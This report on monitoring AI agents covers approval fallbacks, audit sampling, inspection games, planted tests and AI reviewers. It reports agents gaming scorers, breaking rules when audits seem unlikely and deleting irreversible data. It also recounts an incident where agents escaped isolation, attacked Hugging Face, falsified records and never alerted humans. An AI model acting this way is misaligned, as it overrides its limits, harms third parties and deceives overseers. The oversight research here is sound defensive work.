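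Agent platforms often combine several levels of control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may change the details of an action as well as accept or reject it.

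Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of automatic checks that falls back to a person. Edits within the user's project and actions that only read information need no review. A fast model checks all other actions and is deliberately set to flag them readily. If it flags an action, the model checks it again with more careful reasoning. When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person. If no person is available, it stops the agent.

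The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. The reviewing model also checks work that one agent hands to another. Otherwise, the second agent's reviewer could mistake the first agent's instruction for a request from the user.

In early tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated an instruction such as "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as consent to the action. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system and helped strengthen it, the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

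A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean up to 20,000 mistaken blocks a day in the hypothetical firm. After most of them, the agent would only have to try again. The system therefore needs much less human time than one that sends every alarm to a person. But a model decides almost everything, so the firm still needs to examine what the model allowed, by sampling records or having another AI reviewer read them.

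The fallback depends on the judgment of the person who receives it. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. They saw a description of each action but not the model's reason for escalating it. A better prompt would include that reason and the action's likely consequence. For the most serious actions, it would go to someone other than the operator waiting for the task to finish.

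## Checking a sample of records afterwards

After the agents have acted, the hypothetical firm's 50 reviewers can still read 9,000 of the day's five million records. What they learn depends on how the firm picks those 9,000.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a share p of all records contain a violation, and reviewers read n records picked at random. Each record has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, n × p of the sampled records contain a violation.

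| True rate | Violations per day | Violations in the sample | Chance that a day's sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 9 a day | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | About 1 a day | 41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1 every 11 days | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 1 every 111 days | 99% |

By the time the reviewers saw their first one-in-a-million violation, the agents would typically have committed about 555 of them.

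A clean sample also limits how common violations are likely to be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 9,000 clean records, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 3,000 records contain a violation. That would still allow up to 1,667 violations a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need to read three million records without finding a violation, which would take 333 days.

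Random samples are much better at measuring common faults. Their precision depends on how many records people read and hardly at all on the share of the total they read, so reading only 0.18% of the records is not a problem in itself. If a fault occurred in 1 in 1,000 records, the number found each day would vary by chance between about 3 and 15, but a month of samples would give the rate to within about 12%. If a software update doubled the rate, the firm would probably notice within a few days.

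### Reading risky records more often

The firm can look for rare violations by concentrating on the records where a violation would do the most damage. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own sample, the firm has 40,000 such records a day, and its reviewers can read 22.5% of them. If all five of the day's one-in-a-million violations were among these 40,000, reviewers would see about one a day instead of one every 111 days. But they would miss any violation in the other 4.96 million records.

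As a compromise, the firm can read 8,000 irreversible actions and 1,000 others. Irreversible actions are then heavily overrepresented in the sample, so the firm has to *weight* each finding by one divided by the record's chance of selection. The findings below are invented.

| | Irreversible actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 40,000 | 4,960,000 |
| Records read | 8,000 | 1,000 |
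| Chance of selection | 20% | 0.02% |
| Weight of each finding | 5 | 4,960 |
| Violations found | 16 | 1 |
| Estimated violations | 80 | 4,960 |

Without weights, the firm would estimate about 9,400 violations a day from 17 violations in 9,000 records, instead of the weighted estimate of 5,040. Weighting works because a record with a 20% chance of selection appears in one sample out of five and counts five times when it does, so on average it counts once. The firm has to save each record's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to work out that chance later.

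The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off on any one day. Here, a single finding accounts for 98% of the total. If the reviewers had not happened to pick that record, the estimate would have been 80. The firm should average its daily estimates over weeks, or read more of the ordinary records.

Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company sets the chance of selecting each item in proportion to

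views × (riskᵞ + ε)

Here, risk is a score from a safety model, γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items, and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance of selection. An office could replace views with the money at stake or the number of people affected. The score affects only which items are selected. A language model then decides whether each selected item breaks the rules, and people check some of its decisions.

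In three policy areas, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. But favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Raising it to 4 made the margin 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-risk items with very large weights then dominated the result, as in the example above. Making the risk scores much less accurate did less harm, widening the margin of error by 63% but leaving the estimate correct on average.

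### Why some checks must stay random

If a record has no chance of being selected, weighting the sample can't correct for its absence. Risk scores also reflect only the dangers someone has already thought of. In the email case, a firm that scored records by payment size would never have looked at a leak of customer data.

People and agents may also learn what attracts attention. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose how to report the factors behind their answers, with options ranging from the truth to complete omission. Models overwhelmingly left factors out when the chance of an audit depended on the report and the researchers spelled out the payoff of each choice, but they overwhelmingly told the truth when the chance was the same for every report. In a separate calculation, a minimum audit rate of 10% made truthful reporting the best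 option in 98.4% of cases.

The models were much less likely to choose the truthful report when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. This suggests that they were following a stated incentive and were not yet good at finding one themselves. A firm shouldn't rely on this limitation lasting, and its human operators can already work out such incentives. For example, if the firm audits only the tasks that agents report as difficult, both agents and operators have a reason to report that everything went smoothly.

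Random checks also help people judge how far to trust a model that grades agents' work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated correcting a model's judgements with human labels collected beforehand. The average error was 0.188 with 600 labels and still 0.077 with 4,800. Having people label a random 12% of the runs under evaluation reduced it to about 0.02. The firm could not read 12% of its records, or 600,000 a day, but it may not need to, because the number of labels matters more than the share of records labelled.

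A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends taking random samples that bypass the normal review queue, so that reviewers cannot predict which outputs will be reviewed again. This would also let the firm check records that its risk scores and AI reviewers had rated as safe.

### Whether the chance of inspection deters anyone

Checking a sample of records may prevent some violations even if it misses most of them, because people may behave better when they know someone might read their records. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the use of these models in arms control, auditing and environmental monitoring.

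Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, f. One who travels without a ticket pays a fine, b, but only if an inspector appears, which happens with probability p. Their expected cost is therefore p × b, and cheating does not pay if

p ≥ f ÷ b

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check only 5% of passengers. Doubling the fine would halve the number of checks needed.

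The same calculation is less encouraging for the hypothetical firm. Suppose an operator can save $20 worth of time by telling an agent to skip a required check. If reviewers read 0.18% of records at random, the penalty would have to cost the operator about $11,000 to deter this, or about $22,000 if reviewers recognised only half of the violations they read. Losing a job could easily cost that much, but dismissing someone over a $20 shortcut would be unfair, and staff might not believe that a manager would do it.

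Random checks are more likely to catch habits than single lapses. If an operator breaks a rule once, the chance that a reviewer will read that record is 0.18%. If they break it once every working day, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of those records within a year of 250 days is 36%. At ten times a day, it is 99%. A modest penalty could therefore deter routine rule-breaking, but would do little to deter a single serious act. Reading a larger share of high-risk records makes serious acts more likely to be caught.

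In this model, an inspector who reacts to how people behave cannot eliminate cheating. If every passenger paid, checking tickets would waste money, but once the checks stopped, passengers would gain by cheating again. In equilibrium, some passengers always cheat. According to *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), if the inspector instead commits in advance to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The firm should therefore announce how often it checks records, keep the selection secret, and resist cutting the checks after a few months without violations.

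Avenhaus shows in a model of arms control that false accusations weaken the deterrent, because an honest party then risks a penalty too. A firm should therefore confirm a finding before it punishes anyone.

*Operators* fit the model fairly well when they deliberately take shortcuts. They have jobs and reputations to lose, and they can understand an announced rate of inspection. But many violations are mistakes, and penalties cannot deter a leak that the operator didn't notice. Heavy penalties could also make operators less willing to report their own errors, and those reports may be the firm's best source of information about rare errors.

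Firms are better than individuals at weighing a fine against a saving. This helps a regulator only if the fine is larger than what the firm gains by breaking the rule, because otherwise the firm can break the rule and pay the fine. A regulator also usually inspects records that the firm kept, so the firm may be able to lower its chance of detection by keeping poor records. Penalties for missing records would reduce this incentive.

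Agents have no money or career to lose. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how agents behave when they are told about enforcement anyway. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

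Ten of the twelve models followed the rule every time when the instructions stated it as a command and mentioned no penalty. Adding that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400 reduced compliance in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. The agents seem to have weighed the fine as a cost to their employer. Telling the models that another company had been fined raised compliance sharply in some of them, in one case from 8% to 92%.

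Each result comes from at most 25 runs, so small differences mean little, and newer models may behave differently. The large drops are still a good reason not to tell agents that inspections are rare. A firm can announce the inspection rate to its operators, but it should give agents the rule as a plain command and enforce it through the agents' permissions where possible.

In the same experiments, when a user mentioned an urgent deadline and the instructions described weak enforcement, no model followed the regulation more than 9% of the time. Reviewers could therefore sample more of the records in which an operator tells an agent to hurry. Violations would often be easy to recognise, because agents mentioned the rule in 96% of the responses that broke it.

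### Planting test cases to measure the reviewers

All these calculations depend on reviewers recognising a violation when they read one. A firm can measure how often they do by planting canaries among the records, as it can among approval prompts.

Airports call their version *threat image projection*. When a screener reports a weapon, the software reveals whether it was a projected image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did better on the tests were more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

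However, a few tests reveal little about one person. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average, and 0.9 took 481.

The airport planted threats in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, each of the firm's reviewers would see about five planted records a day, reaching 100 tests in roughly four weeks and 214 in about eight. The tests would take up 261 of the firm's 9,000 daily readings, which seems reasonable for learning how reliable the other readings are.

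A firm can use the results to correct its estimates. Dobi and colleagues give the standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of violations and wrongly report 0.05% of clean records. If they report violations in 0.12% of the sample, the true rate is (0.12% − 0.05%) ÷ (70% − 0.05%), or about 0.1%. Of their roughly 11 reports a day, between four and five would be mistaken. That share grows as violations become rarer, and at a true rate of one in a million, nearly every report would be wrong. A second person should therefore check each report before the firm acts on it.

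Planted cases are often too easy. Screeners found 79% of the items in the smuggling tests, but their average score on projected images was higher and at times exceeded 90%. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may recognise the ones they have seen before. An office has the same problem if its planted records all contain the same obvious leak. The office could instead adapt real violations from past investigations, replace them regularly, and treat the resulting catch rate as an upper limit on its catch rate for real violations.

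### Why people miss rare violations

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Many violations would be far rarer than that. If one record in a million contained a violation, a reviewer who reads 180 records a day would come across one about every 22 working years.

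In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined results from 29 publications to find out why this happens. They found that people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, with no reliable sign that they became worse at telling targets from other things. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, but its direction was consistent.

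If reviewers miss violations because they don't expect any, planting more of them should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two different letters among similar shapes and added extra trials that always contained one of the letters. In one experiment, one letter appeared in the extra trials more often than the other. Students found that letter 78.9% of the times it appeared, up from 70.5% without the extra trials. They found the other letter 69.9% of the time, up from 66.9%, a rise small enough to be chance. A firm that planted only examples of leaked customer data might therefore do little to help its reviewers notice an unauthorised payment.

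The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to reduce misses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. All of this research concerns images, and reading an agent's records involves more reasoning. Planted cases are therefore better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

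Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the bias worse, probably because it kept reminding them how rarely targets appear. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted cases, especially missed ones. This is compatible with Caruso's finding, because feedback on planted cases alone makes targets seem more common. After revealing a planted violation in a real record, the firm should have the reviewer reread the original, as airports do with bags, in case it also contains a real violation.

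Planted records test only whether reviewers notice a problem in the records they read. To test the whole system, the firm could have an authorised tester make a live agent break a rule harmlessly, for example by emailing invented customer data to an address the firm controls. This would show whether the software recorded the action, whether the sampling method could select it and whether anyone responded. The firm should keep planted records out of the audit trail so that investigators don't later mistake them for real events.

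### Police body cameras

American police forces have had too many recordings for about a decade. Axon, the largest US supplier of police cameras, stored about 6 terabytes of footage in 2016 and now stores more than 100 petabytes, or over 5,000 years of high-definition video, according to a summary by the criminal justice association NCJA.

People watch very little police body camera footage. A co-founder of Truleo, which sells software for analysing the footage, estimated that most departments review less than 1% of their videos, according to MPR News' *Most police body camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that* (2023). He had a commercial interest in a low figure, but departments often cannot provide a better one. Axios' *Philadelphia Police body camera footage remains largely unreviewed* (2023) reported that the city's police had recorded 560,000 hours since 2015 and could not say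 how much of it anyone had reviewed without a specific complaint. Over the same period, the department destroyed 845,000 videos that nobody had flagged for review.

Experts told Axios that the "gold standard" for such a large department was for supervisors to audit at least 10% of footage. The hypothetical firm would need almost 2,800 reviewers to audit the same share. In practice, departments audit much less. Where supervisors conduct random audits at all, they often check only a limited number of videos a month, according to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*. Many agencies review footage only after certain events, such as arrests.

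A predictable rule can undermine random review, as a case in Los Angeles shows. The police department required random checks of camera use in stops by gang officers, but only when the stop led to no enforcement action. The police chief said officers in the Mission division were suspected of "gaming" this rule by searching cars without justification when they thought nobody would review the video, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). The department found out because a motorist complained.

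If the suspicion is right, the officers responded to the chance of inspection, as the theory predicts, by finding the stops where it was zero. A firm that exempts a category of agent actions from sampling encourages operators to exploit the exemption in the same way. The case also shows that complaints can reveal violations that no sample included.

Police departments are turning to software that can process all their footage. ProPublica reported that Truleo's product, which costs around $50,000 a year, lets supervisors flag behaviour such as profanity, use of force or muting a camera, and that police in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to use it to review all their video. A Stanford team used similar AI methods to help analyse nearly 600 traffic stops by Oakland police, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

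Examining more footage has not necessarily changed how police behave. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) concluded that the new AI programs were doing little to change police culture. It described a Wisconsin case in which AI helped to uncover evidence of what defence lawyers called bad faith by a police department. A lawyer had noticed discrepancies in how an investigator documented his camera use, and the department then handed over 40 hours of video. The software made the footage easier to search, but the defence had a reason to search it and a court in which to use what it found.

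## Using AI to review the records

The hypothetical firm's 50 human reviewers can read 9,000 of its five million daily records. An AI reviewer could read all of them, but people would still have to decide which of the AI's flags are right, and the firm would need some way to find out what the AI missed.

### From records to a verdict

Software first groups the records into cases by their shared run and task identifiers. At about 12 actions per task, five million records make about 417,000 cases. Grouping matters because a record can look harmless by itself. In the email case, a reviewer who saw only the final step, an approved email to a customer, would miss that a rule had blocked an earlier draft.

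A model then scores each case against the firm's rules. Ordinary software can check structural rules, such as a required approval, more cheaply and consistently, so the model is needed only for rules that require interpreting the record.

For cases with high scores, a model writes a summary for the person reviewing them. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes one such system, which converts a long *trace* (the full record of a run) into a structured form, then locates problems, suggests causes and writes a report. Each statement in the summary should link to the records that support it.

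Software then ranks the cases, ideally by the chance of a violation multiplied by the harm it could do. It can also rank the records within a case. *RecordRoute* (2026) trains a ranker on failures people have labelled and uses it to pick the record where diagnosis should start.

A person reads the cases from the top of the list and gives a verdict on each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the model's proposed explanation separately from the verdict a person signs, and accepting "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. It also advises investigators to rule out a broken test, a wrong permission or some other fault in the agent's environment before blaming the agent.

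Finally, people's verdicts go back to whoever maintains the AI reviewer, who can use them to reword its instructions, change the score at which it raises a flag, or retrain it. If people read only the cases it flagged, their verdicts will reveal its false alarms but not the problems it missed, so the list should include some random cases that it passed.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 500 of the day's five million records contain a violation. The AI reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of clean records. Anthropic reported similar rates for auto mode. The share of flags that are real is

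(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of records with a violation, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With these figures, only 2.2% of flags are real.

| Stage | Violations | Clean records |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 500 | 4,999,500 |
| The AI reviewer flags | 450 | 19,998 |
| People read 9,000 flags, chosen at random | 198 | 8,802 |
| People report a violation | 139 | 4 |

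In the last row, people are assumed to recognise 70% of the violations they read and to wrongly report 0.05% of clean records. To read all 20,448 flags, the firm would need 114 reviewers instead of 50.

The result is still far better than reading records at random, where a reviewer would see about one violation a day. But each reviewer would read about 44 false alarms for every real violation, and people who rarely find what they are looking for tend to miss it more often. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

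Fewer false alarms would help much more than a higher catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of flags that are real only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate would almost double that share, to 4.3%. Reviewers could keep up with the flags if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.17%.

A more careful model could also recheck the flags. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real violations, people would receive about 2,400 flags, of which 17% would be real. They could read all of them and have 6,600 readings left for random checks. The recheck would wrongly dismiss 45 violations that the first model had caught.

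Flagging whole cases also reduces the number of flags, but a case takes longer to read than a single record. If the violations fell in 500 different cases and the false-alarm rate per case were also 0.4%, the model would flag about 2,100 cases. A case takes about 13 minutes to read, so the 50 reviewers could finish fewer than 1,400. The false-alarm rate would probably also be higher for cases than for single records, because a longer text gives the model more chances to find something suspicious.

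### What it costs to read everything

Suppliers charge for models by the *token*, a word or part of a word, and prices vary widely between models. A 10-kilobyte record is roughly 2,000 tokens, so the firm's AI reviewer would read about 10 billion tokens a day.

| Price per million tokens read | Daily cost of reading every record once |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $10,000 |
| $5 | $50,000 |

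The tokens a model writes are charged on top of those it reads, usually at a higher price. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each record at $5 per million, the $10,000 bill would rise to $22,500. Paying people $60 an hour to read the same records would cost $10 million a day.

The firm can waste money by making the model reread a case after every action. Reading a 12-record case once takes 24,000 tokens, while rereading all the records so far after each action takes 156,000.

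Checking every record with a cheap model, then checking whatever looks risky with an expensive one, costs much less than using the best model throughout. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to reduce the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. If the firm used a $0.10 model on every record, then had a $5 model read the full case behind the riskiest 1% of records, the total would be about $7,000 a day instead of $50,000. Violations that the cheap model missed would never reach the expensive one, so the firm should also send the expensive model some cases at random.

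### Finding the step that went wrong

A flag is more useful if it tells a person where to look in a long run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The task is to find the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. People also found this hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

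TRAIL, another test from 2025, contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports both the original scores and newer ones. When the best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged an error, it got both the place and the type right 18.3% of the time on research tasks and 5.0% on software tasks. GPT-5.4, a newer model, did no better when it read a whole trace at once, scoring 14.6% and 1.4%. It scored 61.6% and 63.8% when it judged each step separately within the researchers' own system.

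The researchers work for Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in this result. The measure also covers only the errors a reviewer flags, not those it misses. Still, the improvement is large enough to suggest that a firm should not simply give a model a long trace and ask what went wrong. Judging steps separately can miss problems too. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent made up an answer. Step-by-step checks found the made-up answer and a badly formatted tool call, but only a check of the whole run found that the agent had searched poorly and kept repeating failed attempts.

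More recent tests use longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and looked for the earliest decisive error that nobody later repaired. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding the first mistake that people had marked in each failed run. The table gives the best score in each column.

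| Test | Average steps per run | Exact step | Close to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1% | 37.4% (within 5) |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | 28 | 26.8% | 48.7% (within 3) |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 33 | 32.3% | 54.2% (within 3) |
| Rahman and colleagues, science | 10 | 63.2% | 84.2% (within 3) |

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar average, 34.1%, for its own method across seven sets of runs. Stronger models have come out since these tests, and the LongRCA Bench figures come from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On LongRCA Bench, checking steps one at a time did slightly worse than reading the whole run, the opposite of the TRAIL result. One likely reason is that a reviewer gets credit on TRAIL for finding any error, but on LongRCA Bench must find the error that started the trouble, and identifying it often depends on what happened much later.

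Low scores partly reflect real ambiguity. When two people labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs they were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models look worse than they are because most tests accept only one answer when several are defensible. This is a good reason to let an AI reviewer suggest several places to look, and not to blame anyone based on its first choice. The best method on LongRCA Bench identified the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, while always guessing the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

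High scores for finding errors can also mislead. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests that plant errors in runs, including Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs (*ReCast*, 2026). In one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error in all but one run. Models trained on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

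The same thing could happen when the firm trains its AI reviewer on past verdicts. If most confirmed leaks came from the sales team's agents, the reviewer might learn to flag those agents and pass leaks from everyone else. The firm should test a retrained reviewer on violations from other teams and sources before relying on it.

Recognising that a run failed is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, but the models still made many mistakes. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs in the test by Rahman and colleagues but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 55% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the successful runs and caught only 32% of the failures. About half the runs in this test had failed, but in a firm where nearly every case is fine, a 17% false-alarm rate would mean about 71,000 mistaken flags a day. Judging whether software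 works is different from judging whether an agent broke a rule, so the firm would have to measure these rates on its own cases.

The firm should use AI to review runs that passed as well as runs that failed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The automatic test counted the run as a success. Across all the runs, the researchers identified 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which supports having a model read the records in full.

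### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The largest public test of AI review so far followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of unnoticed faults, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

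Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most seem to have wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

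*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt learned from the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model.

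*Checking that the records were complete.* OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

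The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, their estimates were typically within 12 seconds, but one was about nine hours off. A timestamp on every record would have saved them this work.

The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a process much like the pipeline above. In each of 12 searches, the model read every transcript to look for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, looked up the surrounding text and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

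Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation by hand would have been completely infeasible in the same time. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person working full time would need about 34 years to read them all once.

The spending comes to about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board. At that price, the hypothetical firm could afford to investigate a few dozen cases a day this thoroughly, but not all 417,000.

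### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The AI reviewers made several mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. The model also confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to deceive the scorer so often that the investigators merged the two categories.

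It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Wijk said that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". An agent's reasoning describes its actions as sensible steps towards a goal, and a reviewer that reads millions of tokens of it may accept that account. Hiding the agent's reasoning from a separate AI reviewer, as auto mode does, could reduce this effect, but the reviewer would lose evidence of what the agent intended.

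At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, were false in places because agents had interfered with what the record showed. An early search for deception had missed all of them, and the later search that found them still missed some known examples, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out more subtle cases.

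The investigators also could not rule out that the AI reviewers had lied to them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change with future models.

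The AI reviewers' work was hard to check because they wrote well over a thousand pages and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The agents on the board also used their own jargon, so short extracts made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators admit they often had to defer to the AI. They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. Better instructions helped somewhat.

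### Terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded a later stage in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

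The investigators could read the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices and could not query the model behind most of the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided the API credits.

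Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. He considered the break-in at OpenAI itself more revealing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outside experts already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

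The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, which influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and inviting them back when they found gaps in the data. The return visits mattered because the investigators learned about the falsified transcripts only on the third, and would have missed them had they accepted the first set of records.

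### Checking the AI reviewer

*Having people reread random cases* is the most direct check. To limit automation bias, people should reach a verdict before seeing the AI reviewer's. Rereading works well for finding common errors, such as misunderstanding a rule, but badly for finding rare misses. In the example above, the AI reviewer misses 50 violations among the nearly five million records it does not flag. People rereading 1,000 of those records a day would find a miss about once every 100 days. Planted test cases can measure the miss rate much faster.

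*Using a different model* helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of violations independently, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. The firm can measure the overlap with planted violations. If each model misses 20 out of 200, independent errors would produce about two shared misses, so 15 would be a warning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that combining several automated readers does not by itself make their conclusions reliable.

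Very different methods may complement each other better than two similar models. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that looked only at the words in each step, using 163 failed runs. Each found the right step in 82 runs, but both were right in only 36, so at least one was right in 128. The program did well mainly on planted errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller in real use. Someone would also have to decide which answer to believe when the two disagreed.

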